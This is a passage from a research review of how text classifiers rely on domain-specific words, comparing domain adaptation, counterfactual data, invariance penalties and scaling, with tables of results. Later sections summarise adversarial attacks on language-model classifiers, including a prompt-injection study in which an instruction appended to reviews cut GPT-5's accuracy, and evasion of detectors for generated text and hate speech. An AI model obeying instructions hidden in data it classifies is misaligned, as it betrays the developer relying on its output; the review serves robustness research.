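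Something similar can happen with words. If alignment removes "thriller" and "battery" because they reveal the domain, the classifier can no longer distinguish "predictable" as a complaint about a thriller from "predictable" as a compliment about a battery.

Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on three collections of digit images. Accuracy in the new domain rose quickly in the first few rounds of training, then gradually declined while accuracy in the training domain kept improving. The decline fits their theory, because the digits occur in different proportions in the three collections, but it could have other causes. A developer without labels from the new domain would have trouble noticing it.

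### Keeping information about the class

One remedy is to align the domains separately for each class, so that positive reviews in one domain resemble positive reviews in the other, and likewise for negative ones. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) takes this approach. If the match within each class were exact, a classifier that got 5 per cent of each class wrong in the training domain would also get 5 per cent of each class wrong in the new one, whatever the proportions of positive and negative reviews.

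However, this requires knowing, or at least estimating, the classes in the new domain. That is easier with attacked text because each edited text is a copy of a labelled one. A developer can therefore align the classes separately without guessing any labels. Formento and colleagues suggest this as a next step for SemRoDe. It would also prevent edited positive reviews from ending up among the clean negative ones.

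Wu, Inkpen and El-Roby (2022), in *Maximum Batch Frobenius Norm for Multi-Domain Text Classification*, take a different approach to the loss of class information in multi-domain classification, where every domain has some labelled text. Citing earlier work, they argue that alignment distorts the original features and makes the classes harder to separate. Because a word like "fast" can be praise in one domain and a complaint in another, they combine shared features with private ones for each domain, as Li, Baldwin and Cohn do.

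The method's new term makes the classifier more confident on unlabelled texts. The term is the Frobenius norm of the table of predictions for a batch of texts, calculated by squaring every class probability, adding up the squares and taking the square root. With two classes, a text with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 adds 0.5 to the sum, one with 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.82, and a completely certain prediction adds 1. Training increases the norm while continuing to reduce errors on the labelled texts.

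This gave an average accuracy of 87.7 per cent on the Amazon reviews, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best earlier method, and 90.1 per cent on a collection of 16 review domains, compared with 89.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how much class information alignment had removed, so the results don't confirm that reducing this loss caused the improvement. The extra term might help only because it uses the unlabelled texts.

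They didn't test the classifier under attack either. Greater confidence doesn't guarantee robustness, as Croce and colleagues found with the image defence that raised confidence. A classifier could become more confident about every ordinary review and still change its answer when an attacker replaces "excellent" with a rarer word.

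## Can training data or penalties reduce reliance on domain-variant features?

Changing the training data or adding a penalty can make a classifier rely less on some domain-variant features, and this often raises its accuracy in new domains by a few points. It is much less clear whether these methods make the classifier harder to attack, because most of the experiments measured accuracy in new domains and didn't include an attack.

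### Finding the suspect words

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) looks for words that matter to a classifier in one dataset but not in another.

1. Train a BERT-based classifier and record how much attention it gives each word when it summarises a text. Average the scores over all texts, with a deduction for rare words, which can score high by accident.
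2. Run the same classifier on a second dataset and score the words again. Put both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and rank the words by the difference.
3. In every text that contains a suspect word, replace it with near-synonyms. If accuracy hardly changes, take the word off the list.
4. Hide the remaining words from the classifier during training, in use, or both.

"Great" should score high for both films and restaurants, so the difference between its two scores is small. "Spielberg" scores high only for films, but so does "ambitious", which is real praise. Step 3 is meant to recover words like "ambitious".

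Step 3 resembles an attack, such as changing "bread" to "loaf" to make the classifier label a negative kitchenware review positive. The words that stay on the list are therefore supposed to be both domain-variant and non-robust. But the step assumes that the classifier handles synonyms of real opinion words correctly, and synonym attacks succeed because classifiers often don't. For example, "well-written" could stay on the list just because the classifier gives "nicely written" a lower weight.

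Three people judged whether each suspect word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 words they confirmed as spurious.

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2 (films)** | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| **Yelp** | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| **Amazon kitchenware** | 78 | 100 | 100 |

The kitchenware list was mostly brands and objects, such as "Pyrex" and "utensils". For films, about two thirds of the final list was still wrong, so masking all of it would have discarded real evidence. Wang and colleagues masked only the words that people had confirmed. The next table shows how this affected accuracy in new domains.

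| Trained on | Tested on | Original classifier | Words hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | Kitchenware | 87.43 | 87.72 |
| **SST-2** | Electronics | 84.30 | 84.13 |
| **Kitchenware** | SST-2 | 71.45 | 72.82 |
| **Kitchenware** | Electronics | 98.22 | 98.60 |
| **Electronics** | SST-2 | 73.05 | 74.08 |
| **Electronics** | Kitchenware | 98.79 | 98.79 |

The average gain is about half a point. Hiding the words from the trained classifier, without retraining it, changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the classifier may not have depended on them much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention is an imperfect guide to what drives a decision. Their main results don't include accuracy under attack.

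*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) describes another way to look for spurious associations, without comparing datasets. It examines which words lie close to each other in a model's internal representation before and after training on the task. If "Spielberg" starts out near other directors and ends up near "excellent", the model has probably learned a spurious association. As a remedy, the paper proposes a penalty that limits how far training can change the model.

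### Editing texts until the label changes

A developer can add training examples that break the association between certain words and the label, instead of hiding those words. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while changing as little as possible. One editor turned a "thoroughly captivating" thriller-drama into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. The label changes from positive to negative but "thriller-drama" remains, so if the training data contains both versions, that word appears once with each label.

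Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror" and 80 of them are negative. Editors reverse the opinion in all 100 but keep the word "horror", which gives 80 positive copies and 20 negative ones. The combined set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so P(positive | "horror") rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the word stops predicting the label. "Captivating" remains informative because editors remove it when they make a review negative.

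In the real data, linear classifiers trained on the original reviews similarly gave large weights to "horror" and "romantic", but neither word predicted sentiment in the combined data.

Kaushik and colleagues then compared classifiers trained on about 3,400 ordinary film reviews with classifiers trained on the same number of reviews, half of them edited. The figures are the percentages of texts from new domains that were classified correctly.

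| Classifier | Training reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Ordinary | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| | Half edited | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| **Bidirectional LSTM** | Ordinary | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| | Half edited | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| **BERT** | Ordinary | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| | Half edited | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

BERT gained about four points on average but lost 1.7 points on ordinary film reviews. The average gain was far larger than the gain from domain-adversarial training on Amazon reviews. However, both training sets were small.

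Kaushik and colleagues didn't test these classifiers against adversarial attacks. Their edits change a text's label, whereas adversarial training uses edits that keep it. Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that edits that change the label make a classifier less likely to underreact to a change in meaning, while edits that keep the label stop it overreacting to harmless changes. Adversarial attacks exploit overreaction. Counterfactual data could stop an attacker from exploiting "horror", but it doesn't train the classifier to treat "captivating" and "engrossing" as similar.

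### When the edits are too narrow

Joshi and He are mainly concerned that editors change only some of the features that matter. In their example from SNLI, the first sentence describes a woman next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second sentence, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. Only the verb differs between the two versions, so a classifier trained on such pairs can learn to check verbs and ignore numbers. It may then miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

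The invented figures below show why. Each is the average product of a feature's value and the label, so a positive figure means the feature points to the right label on average.

| Feature | Original texts | Edited copies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verb (edited)** | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| **Number (useful, not edited)** | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| **Spurious cue (not edited)** | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

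When a text is edited to flip its label, the unedited features keep their values, so their association with the label cancels out. The training data then no longer distinguishes useful features from spurious ones among those left unedited. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that a classifier trained with edited texts can do worse than one trained without them if the edited features carry too little of the useful signal.

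They found the same problem in practice when they trained RoBERTa on 700 original SNLI pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. Compared with training on the same amount of ordinary data, training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on insertion edits from 74.9 to 79.3 per cent. But it lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 67.8 per cent on edits that swapped single words, and from 69.3 to 55.0 per cent on edits involving negation. Mixing more types of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, improved accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset drawn from many kinds of text.

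Even a mixture of edits didn't reliably beat ordinary data. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2 per cent with edited data and 59.7 without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0 with it and 73.8 without. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found no advantage for edited data over a similar amount of ordinary data. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pretrained models can learn from the few ordinary examples that contradict a spurious pattern, though they still fail when there are too few. This may be one reason edited data didn't reliably help.

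The edits can also strengthen a spurious association. Sentences with negation words were contradictions even more often in the edited SNLI data than in the original. Joshi and He tested classifiers on two sets of pairs that contained negation but weren't contradictions. Classifiers trained on edited data had accuracies of 49.6 and 55.7 per cent, compared with 57.5 and 63.3 per cent for those trained on ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues exploited the same association between negation and contradiction with the trigger "nobody", so training on edited data might make their attack more effective, though Joshi and He didn't test this.

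Less restrictive edits may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to generate looser rewrites of film reviews. Classifiers trained on these did better in most new domains than classifiers trained on the human edits.

### Invariant risk minimisation

If labelled texts from several domains are available, a penalty can compare how features relate to the label in each. The best-known method of this kind is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and co-authors proposed in 2019. It looks for features that allow one classifier to be the best choice in every domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes it as a constrained problem:

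minimise Σ R_d(w∘Φ) over the domains d, subject to w ∈ argmin_v R_d(v∘Φ) for every d

Here Φ turns a text into features, w turns the features into an answer, and R_d is the average loss in domain d. The word "predictable" fails the condition because its best weight is negative for thrillers and positive for batteries. Domain-adversarial training can miss this difference.

The condition is hard to enforce directly, because checking it means finding the best classifier for each domain. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives the practical version, which replaces the condition with a penalty:

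L = Σ [ R_d(h) + α‖∇_t R_d(t · h)‖² ], with the gradient taken at t = 1

The number t multiplies the output of the whole classifier h. If scaling that output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, the gradient for that domain isn't zero and training adds a penalty.

For example, suppose one feature matches the label in 95 per cent of reviews in domain A and 75 per cent in domain B, and another matches it in 80 per cent of reviews in both. If labels and features are +1 or −1 and the loss is squared error, the best single weight is 0.7 for the first feature and 0.6 for the second.

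| Feature used | Loss in A | Loss in B | Sum | Penalty, α = 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain-variant** | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.59 |
| **Domain-invariant** | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |

Ordinary training would choose the domain-variant feature, and the penalty reverses the choice.

A classifier that outputs zero for every text also has a penalty of zero, because multiplying zero by t changes nothing. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) appears to contain a case of this. On a synthetic classification task, the penalised classifier had a loss of 0.69 on both training and test data, which is the loss of a two-class classifier that always gives each class a probability of one half. Ordinary training had a loss of 0.24 on the training data and 1.16 on the test data, so the penalised classifier had a lower test loss without having learned anything useful.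 A different optimisation procedure gave a training loss of 0.40 and a test loss of 0.51, so the outcome depends heavily on how the developer applies the penalty.

The penalty is also computed only on the training data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a classifier that behaves like the ideal invariant classifier on nearly all the training data and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny, but it has the weaknesses of ordinary training in a domain far enough from the training domains. Heavily edited text might be just as different from the training data.

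A third problem is that a spurious feature can be stable across all the training domains. The penalty can't detect such features, so *Conditional entropy minimization principle* adds a separate step to filter them out.

Ordinary training on the pooled data is also hard to improve on. Gokhale and colleagues cite a large comparison on images in which it outperformed invariant risk minimisation and other specialised methods, and a later study with similar findings on text. Researchers are still extending invariant risk minimisation, for example in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), which also describes a variant that infers unlabelled domains from extra information about each example.

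All these results concern error on new data, which is separate from accuracy under attack. Neither the penalty nor domain-adversarial training stops a classifier from giving two synonyms very different weights.

### Penalties for a known feature

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs only one training domain, but the developer must name the feature, Z, that the classifier should ignore, such as a film's genre. The goal is to make the prediction counterfactually invariant to Z, just as the true label in Eisenstein's example is counterfactually invariant to "pizza".

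Training data almost never contains the same review written about another genre, so the developer can't directly check whether a classifier relies on genre (Z). Veitch and colleagues therefore penalise statistical signs of that reliance. Which sign to penalise depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

A star rating reflects an opinion that the reviewer held before writing, so Veitch and colleagues treat the label as a cause of the text. When the label is a helpfulness vote, the text is a cause of the label, because readers vote after reading the review.

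- The marginal penalty is MMD[P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1)]. It suits cases where the text causes the label and some common cause links the label to Z.
- The conditional penalty is the sum, over both labels y, of MMD[P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y)]. It suits cases where the label causes the text.

MMD is the measure SemRoDe uses for the distance between groups, and f(X) is the classifier's output for a text X. The first formula compares the outputs for all texts with Z to those for all texts without it. The second makes this comparison separately for each label.

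Suppose a collection has 100 horror reviews, 20 of them positive, and 100 romance reviews, 80 of them positive. A perfect classifier labels 20 horror reviews and 80 romance reviews positive, and because these numbers differ, its marginal penalty is above zero. To bring that penalty to zero, the classifier must label the same number positive in each genre, which means at least 60 errors. The conditional penalty compares positive horror reviews with positive romance reviews, and negative with negative, so it is zero for the perfect classifier.

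Veitch and colleagues' experiments mostly support this. In one, they added a marker to "the" and "a" in clothing reviews, so that these words carried information about the rating. They then swapped the markers and counted how often the prediction changed. The conditional penalty reduced this rate to 1.4 per cent. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8 per cent, and strong versions of that penalty badly reduced ordinary accuracy.

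In another experiment, classifiers had to predict whether a product belonged to the clothing category while ignoring sentiment. Training with the marginal penalty made their predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than training without a penalty.

The matching penalty also helped when the link between Z and the label changed. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict helpfulness votes from reviews in which sentiment and helpfulness were negatively associated. When they made the association strongly positive in the test data, the classifier without a penalty did worse than chance. Classifiers with the matching penalty did better, though their ordinary accuracy was somewhat lower. On MNLI, they grouped sentence pairs by label and by whether they contained negation. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, but the marginal penalty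 didn't help.

Swapping markers or adjectives tests robustness to one kind of edit that the experimenter chose in advance. An attacker would search for the most damaging edit, which Veitch and colleagues didn't do. Their method also can't protect against features the developer hasn't thought of. Cross-dataset detection could supply candidates for Z, but people would still have to check them.

### Learning from a single domain

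Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *IMO*, try to find invariant features with one training domain and no list of features to ignore. Their method adds masks to a pretrained model, in most tests the encoder of the language model BART. Each mask has a weight rᵢ and a threshold sᵢ for every number in a layer's representation:

mᵢ = rᵢ if |rᵢ| ≥ sᵢ, and 0 otherwise

L = L_CE + α Σ exp(−sᵢ)

The second term of the loss rewards high thresholds, which set more numbers to zero. Training adds masks from the top layer down, freezing each one before adding the next. The classifier also uses the numbers it keeps in the top layer to choose which words to attend to.

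The method did well on sentiment in new domains. Feng and colleagues trained the model on one of four collections (IMDB, Amazon, Yelp and tweets) and tested it on the others. Its accuracy averaged 91.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 for ordinary BART and 88.7 for the version of ChatGPT then available. With only 1,000 Amazon reviews for training, it averaged 88.2 per cent in new domains, compared with 68.4 for the same model without masks or attention.

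The model still averaged 89.0 per cent without the masks, so much of the gain came from the attention component. The order of training mattered even more. Starting with the bottom layer reduced the average to 73.3 per cent, well below plain BART.

Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on only the features that the masks had removed. It classified 89.0 per cent of Yelp reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell by 11.2 points on tweets. The full method was 95.9 per cent accurate on Yelp reviews and lost 4.3 points on tweets. The removed features were therefore less stable across domains, though they still contained a good deal of useful evidence.

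Training data from one domain can't show which cues will fail elsewhere, so it is harder to explain why one domain should be enough. Feng and colleagues argue that spurious features add no information about the label once the classifier uses the features that cause it, so the classifier can drop them without losing accuracy. Their argument assumes that the label doesn't affect the text, because annotators assign labels after the text is written. Veitch and colleagues assume the opposite for star ratings. If a reviewer's opinion shapes the text, genre can add information about the rating even when the classifier already uses all the opinion words, so the method may keep genre to preserve accuracy. The information-bottleneck defence has a similar limitation.

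Feng and colleagues measured only accuracy in new domains. Their method could make attacks easier, because an attacker has fewer words to change when the classifier relies on a few words such as "great".

### Studies that include attacks

At least one study has tested label-changing data under attack. In *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) generated training texts automatically. Some of their transformations reverse the label, for instance by turning "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza". Others combine texts from two classes and give the result a mixed label. Training on such data gave the highest accuracy on the original test sets in 16 of 18 comparisons, but those tests didn't involve new domains.

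Under attack, 12 set-ups were more robust than ordinary training, and 11 of them used label-changing transformations. But 8 of the 10 training methods that Harel-Canada and colleagues compared with ordinary training used such transformations, so one would expect about 10 of the 12 even if the type of transformation made no difference. The study also used only 3,300 adversarial texts across six datasets and 11 training methods, or about 50 per combination if it divided them evenly.

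Gokhale and colleagues point out that studies usually test models on new domains or against attacks, but not both. Their comparison on SNLI, described earlier, measured both. Correcting for known biases, the method closest to a penalty on spurious features, slightly improved performance on both but substantially reduced clean accuracy.

They also ran a small experiment with 10,000 points on a plane, a fifth of which formed clusters that made position a misleading clue to the class. Discarding 90 per cent of the data removed all these clusters, but a linear classifier trained on the rest did worse than one trained on all the data, both on new data and under attack. The experiment didn't separate the effect of removing the clusters from the effect of training on far fewer points.

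## Do current models still rely on domain-variant features?

Current models still rely on some domain-variant features, and small edits can still fool them. Larger models and better pretraining help on some tasks but not on others. The clearest evidence that the two weaknesses can share a cause comes from an artificial experiment where researchers taught models a misleading link between sentence structure and subject. Studies of machine-generated text detection and hate-speech detection have found both weaknesses but haven't shown that one explains the other.

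### Large language models as classifiers

Most of the experiments described so far used small networks or BERT. A large language model has billions of weights and learns from a very large collection of text before it is given a specific task. A developer can fine-tune it for classification by replacing its output layer with a classification layer and training it further on labelled texts. A developer can also prompt it, without labelled texts. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) explains that the model then receives a description of the task along with the text and writes its answer in words, which a program matches to a class.

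Broad pretraining could make domain-variant features less harmful, even if models still rely on them. A classifier trained only on book reviews can't learn that "predictable", a criticism of a thriller, is a compliment for a battery. A model pretrained on text about both might learn both uses and tell from the context which one applies.

### Accuracy in new domains

A standard test of new-domain performance is BOSS, a 2023 benchmark covering five tasks. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large training dataset, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment, and three datasets from new domains. The new-domain datasets were chosen because their content differed from the training data and a baseline model did much worse on them, so the drops in accuracy on BOSS are probably larger than those in a typical new domain.

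*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that BOSS showed models with better results in the training domain also tended to do better in new domains. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) provides an exception. It compares small classifiers, trained to recognise unsafe requests to chatbots, with a prompted model that has eight billion weights. Every classifier beat the prompted model in the training domain, but did worse on adversarial requests and wrongly flagged many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

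The small classifiers may have learned to treat certain words as signs of an unsafe request, which would explain these results. But the prompted model was also about 20 times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training on one domain from the effect of size.

### Does a larger model resist attacks better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested how model size affects robustness to adversarial attacks. They fine-tuned classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, on 20,000 labelled examples per task. Their main attack uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens (words or parts of words) for each text and adds them to the end. The original text stays intact, so the correct label should stay the same, and the researchers checked this by hand on a sample.

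The table shows three of the tasks for Pythia. The smallest classifier has 7.6 million weights and the largest has 11.6 billion. Clean accuracy is the lowest from several training runs.

| Task | Clean accuracy, smallest | Clean accuracy, largest | Effect of size on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews (IMDB)** | 86.1% | 95.5% | Fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| **Spam** | 98.0% | 99.0% | Rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion weights |
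| **Which of two words is longer** | 87.6% | 96.0% | No clear change |

On film reviews, the largest classifier would keep an accuracy of at least 76 per cent under this attack, while the smallest would get almost everything wrong. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another that was more than 50 times smaller. In Qwen2.5, a newer family, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam, where the smallest and largest were both 99.5 per cent accurate without an attack. Howe and colleagues adjusted the strength of the attack to each task, so its success rates can be compared between models but not between tasks.

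Size did help when combined with adversarial training. Five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, although each round took more computation. For a model of any given size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed to achieve the same success rate.

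The protection also depended on where the attacker put the extra tokens. The models were trained on texts with tokens added at the end. Larger models could also resist tokens inserted 90 per cent of the way through a text, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. The models seem to have learned partly to ignore tokens near the end of a text, rather than irrelevant text in general.

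Howe and colleagues found that size alone is an unreliable defence. But they didn't test the classifiers in new domains or examine which features the added tokens exploited, so their results don't show whether larger models rely less on domain-variant features.

### Results for prompted models

Yang and colleagues, whose small study of the correlation between the two kinds of robustness appeared earlier, report both for the same prompted models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without any defence. One test uses product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart, and the other two use adversarial versions of SST-2, one of which changes the wording of the instruction.

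| Model | Product reviews | SST-2, edited instructions | SST-2, adversarial benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2, 7 billion weights** | 71.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 |
| **Llama 2, 13 billion weights** | 75.7 | 77.4 | 62.0 |
| **Mixtral** | 80.7 | 80.2 | 73.1 |

The larger Llama model did better on the product reviews and with edited instructions, but 12 points worse on the adversarial benchmark. The study doesn't report accuracy on unedited SST-2 sentences, so the figures don't show how much the edits lowered accuracy.

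The near-zero correlation that Yang and colleagues reported for the smaller Llama model also looks unreliable. They give its accuracy on medical cases with one defence as 60 per cent, but its recall as 16 per cent. In nearly every other result for the medical cases and product reviews, the two figures are equal or almost equal, so 60 is probably a misprint for 16. If they used the wrong figure to calculate the correlation, it could have distorted the result.

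Small edits can fool more recent models too. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) gives an example in which two word substitutions changed the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3's answer for a film-review sentence from positive to negative. Attacks succeeded more often when they could replace more words or, as with SemRoDe, choose from more synonyms.

Unlike conventional classifiers, prompted models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the input text contains an instruction that the model may follow instead of the developer's. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) reports sentiment accuracy with and without such an instruction at the end of the text.

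| Model | Unedited text (%) | With the addition (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 93.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 |
| **GPT-4o** | 90.5 | 85.0 | 5.5 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 88.0 | 82.5 | 5.5 |
| **Llama 3.2** | 89.0 | 67.5 | 21.5 |
| **Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights** | 73.0 | 50.0 | 23.0 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model on unedited text but lost the most accuracy under attack, which shows that a newer, more accurate model can be easier to attack. It lost accuracy because it failed to separate instructions from the text it was classifying, so the result is not evidence about learned associations between words and labels.

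Even when shown worked examples, GPT-5 was still only 49.4 per cent accurate under attack. The paper's defence renames the classes. Names that still suggested positive or negative sentiment raised GPT-5's accuracy to 58.0 per cent, but improved accuracy for only three of the nine models tested.

### Sentence structure as a misleading feature

A large language model can also learn associations with sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. In their example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

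They tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 artificial examples of facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's genre, had its own template. The researchers call each type a domain, although these are narrower than domains such as book reviews. They then asked the models for facts using either the usual template or one from another type of fact. The figures are the shares of answers that matched the original fact.

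| Change to the wording | 1 billion weights, usual template | 1 billion, other template | 13 billion, usual template | 13 billion, other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| **Synonyms** | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| **Opposite meaning** | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| **Paraphrase with a new structure** | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Reversing a prompt's meaning hardly affected the answers as long as its structure stayed the same. Using a template from another domain cut the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 0.94 to 0.40, even though the researchers wrote all the templates to express the same neutral relationship. With the usual template, the larger model handled paraphrases much better than the smaller one, but it did only slightly better when the template came from another domain.

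The templates were domain-variant because each occurred with only one type of fact in training. Changing the template while keeping the meaning was enough to cause errors. In this experiment, one learned association explains both the failure across domains and the sensitivity to rewording. But the researchers deliberately created that association, and their edits changed whole sentences instead of a word or two.

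The evidence from models in ordinary use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested instructions for classifying the sentiment of tweets, replacing some words in each instruction with synonyms. OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 on templates they counted as familiar and 0.48 on the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

Part of this drop comes from how the researchers sorted the templates. For each tweet, they counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if the model had answered incorrectly. Changing a few words in a prompt that has already failed will often produce another failure, whatever caused the first one. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't confirm whether GPT-4o and Llama 4 had seen these templates in training, so their explanation for those models is speculative. They didn't test reasoning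 models.

### Detecting machine-generated text

A detector of machine-generated text is a classifier that predicts whether a person or a language model wrote a text. It may have to classify text on topics and in genres that weren't in its training data, or text from language models released after it was built. People who want to pass off generated text as their own can also edit it.

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for detectors of machine-generated text. It has more than six million generated texts from 11 language models in eight domains, and includes 11 types of adversarial attack. The researchers tested 12 detectors, some of them claimed to be at least 99 per cent accurate. They report that attacks, unfamiliar language models and changes in how a model selects its words easily fooled current detectors.

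*Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on changes of domain. Its basic detector uses RoBERTa to turn each text into a list of numbers, which a linear classifier then labels. The detector was almost perfect in its training domain, and the table gives its average accuracy in other domains.

| | Wikipedia | WikiHow | Reddit | PeerRead (paper reviews) | arXiv (scientific papers) |
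|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested on this domain, trained on others (%)** | 57.2 | 54.7 | 64.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 |
| **Trained on this domain, tested on others (%)** | 72.5 | 61.8 | 76.3 | 66.3 | 55.2 |
| **Question marks per text** | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The average across these pairs is 66.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The paper's headline average of 73.0 per cent appears to include the near-perfect results from the training domains. When the language model that generated the text was new, rather than the domain, the same calculation gives an average of 78.8 per cent, compared with a headline figure of 82.8 per cent.

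Detectors trained on other domains did best on scientific papers, but detectors trained on scientific papers did worst on other domains. Domain divergence can't explain this difference, because the divergence between two domains is the same in both directions. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that WikiHow and arXiv have unusual punctuation and sentence lengths, which could mislead a detector. They add that it is generally hard to predict which domain changes will cause problems.

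They then tried to remove the misleading features. One of their methods, concept erasure, finds the directions in the list of numbers that reveal a property such as sentence structure, and subtracts them:

ẑ = z − P(z)

Here z is the original list and P(z) is the part of it that lies in those directions. If z is (3, 4) and only the first number encodes sentence structure, ẑ is (0, 4). A linear classifier can then no longer use the property. Another method deletes numbers from the list based on how their removal affects accuracy in a different domain. A third switches off some of the network's attention heads, which combine information from different words.

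The next table shows results on a second collection, with text by two language models in three domains. Phi-2 is a larger model that, unlike BERT and RoBERTa, processes each word using only the words before it.

| Model | Information removed | New domain (%) | New text generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RoBERTa** | None | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| | Sentence structure | 86.7 | 71.4 |
| | Selected attention heads | 86.6 | 79.3 |
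| **BERT** | None | 82.4 | 81.9 |
| | Sentence structure | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| | Selected numbers | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| **Phi-2** | None | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| | Sentence structure | 91.8 | 91.5 |
| | Selected numbers | 93.1 | 89.9 |

BERT with selected numbers removed nearly matched Phi-2 in new domains. The same removal barely helped Phi-2 there and lowered its accuracy on text from a new generator. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa store different properties of a text more separately than Phi-2 does, which makes it easier to remove one without damaging the others.

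The largest gains also relied on information that a developer might not have. The researchers used Wikipedia and Reddit, two of the three domains in the test, to choose which of BERT's numbers to delete. They chose RoBERTa's attention heads using samples from every domain and text generator. The same selections generally made little difference on their first collection, compared with removing nothing. Erasing sentence structure didn't require this information, but it gained less than three points.

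Removing BERT's selected numbers made a text's sentence length and structure much harder to predict from the remaining ones. Together with the gains in accuracy, this is fairly good evidence that domain-variant information caused some of the errors in new domains. But Kuznetsov and colleagues didn't test paraphrased or edited text, so their study can't show whether the same information makes a detector easier to fool. RAID shows that both weaknesses exist, but it doesn't show that they have a common cause either.

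Poor accuracy in new domains and vulnerability to attack could well have different causes. When Kuznetsov and colleagues erased information that helps recognise malformed sentences, detectors did worse on text from new generators. They conclude that a detector should rely on signs of inconsistency. Such signs may hold across domains, but someone could alter some of them by adding a few spelling mistakes. A detector that relies on them might therefore become more accurate in new domains without becoming harder to fool. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes a more recent detector that also uses directions in a model's internal representation. No known study has tested attacks on a detector before and after removing domain-related directions.

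### Detecting hate speech and abuse

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl and colleagues described hate-speech detectors that also failed on other datasets and were fragile to small edits. People who write abusive comments have a reason to avoid detection, so attacks are a more realistic concern for hate-speech detection than for product reviews.

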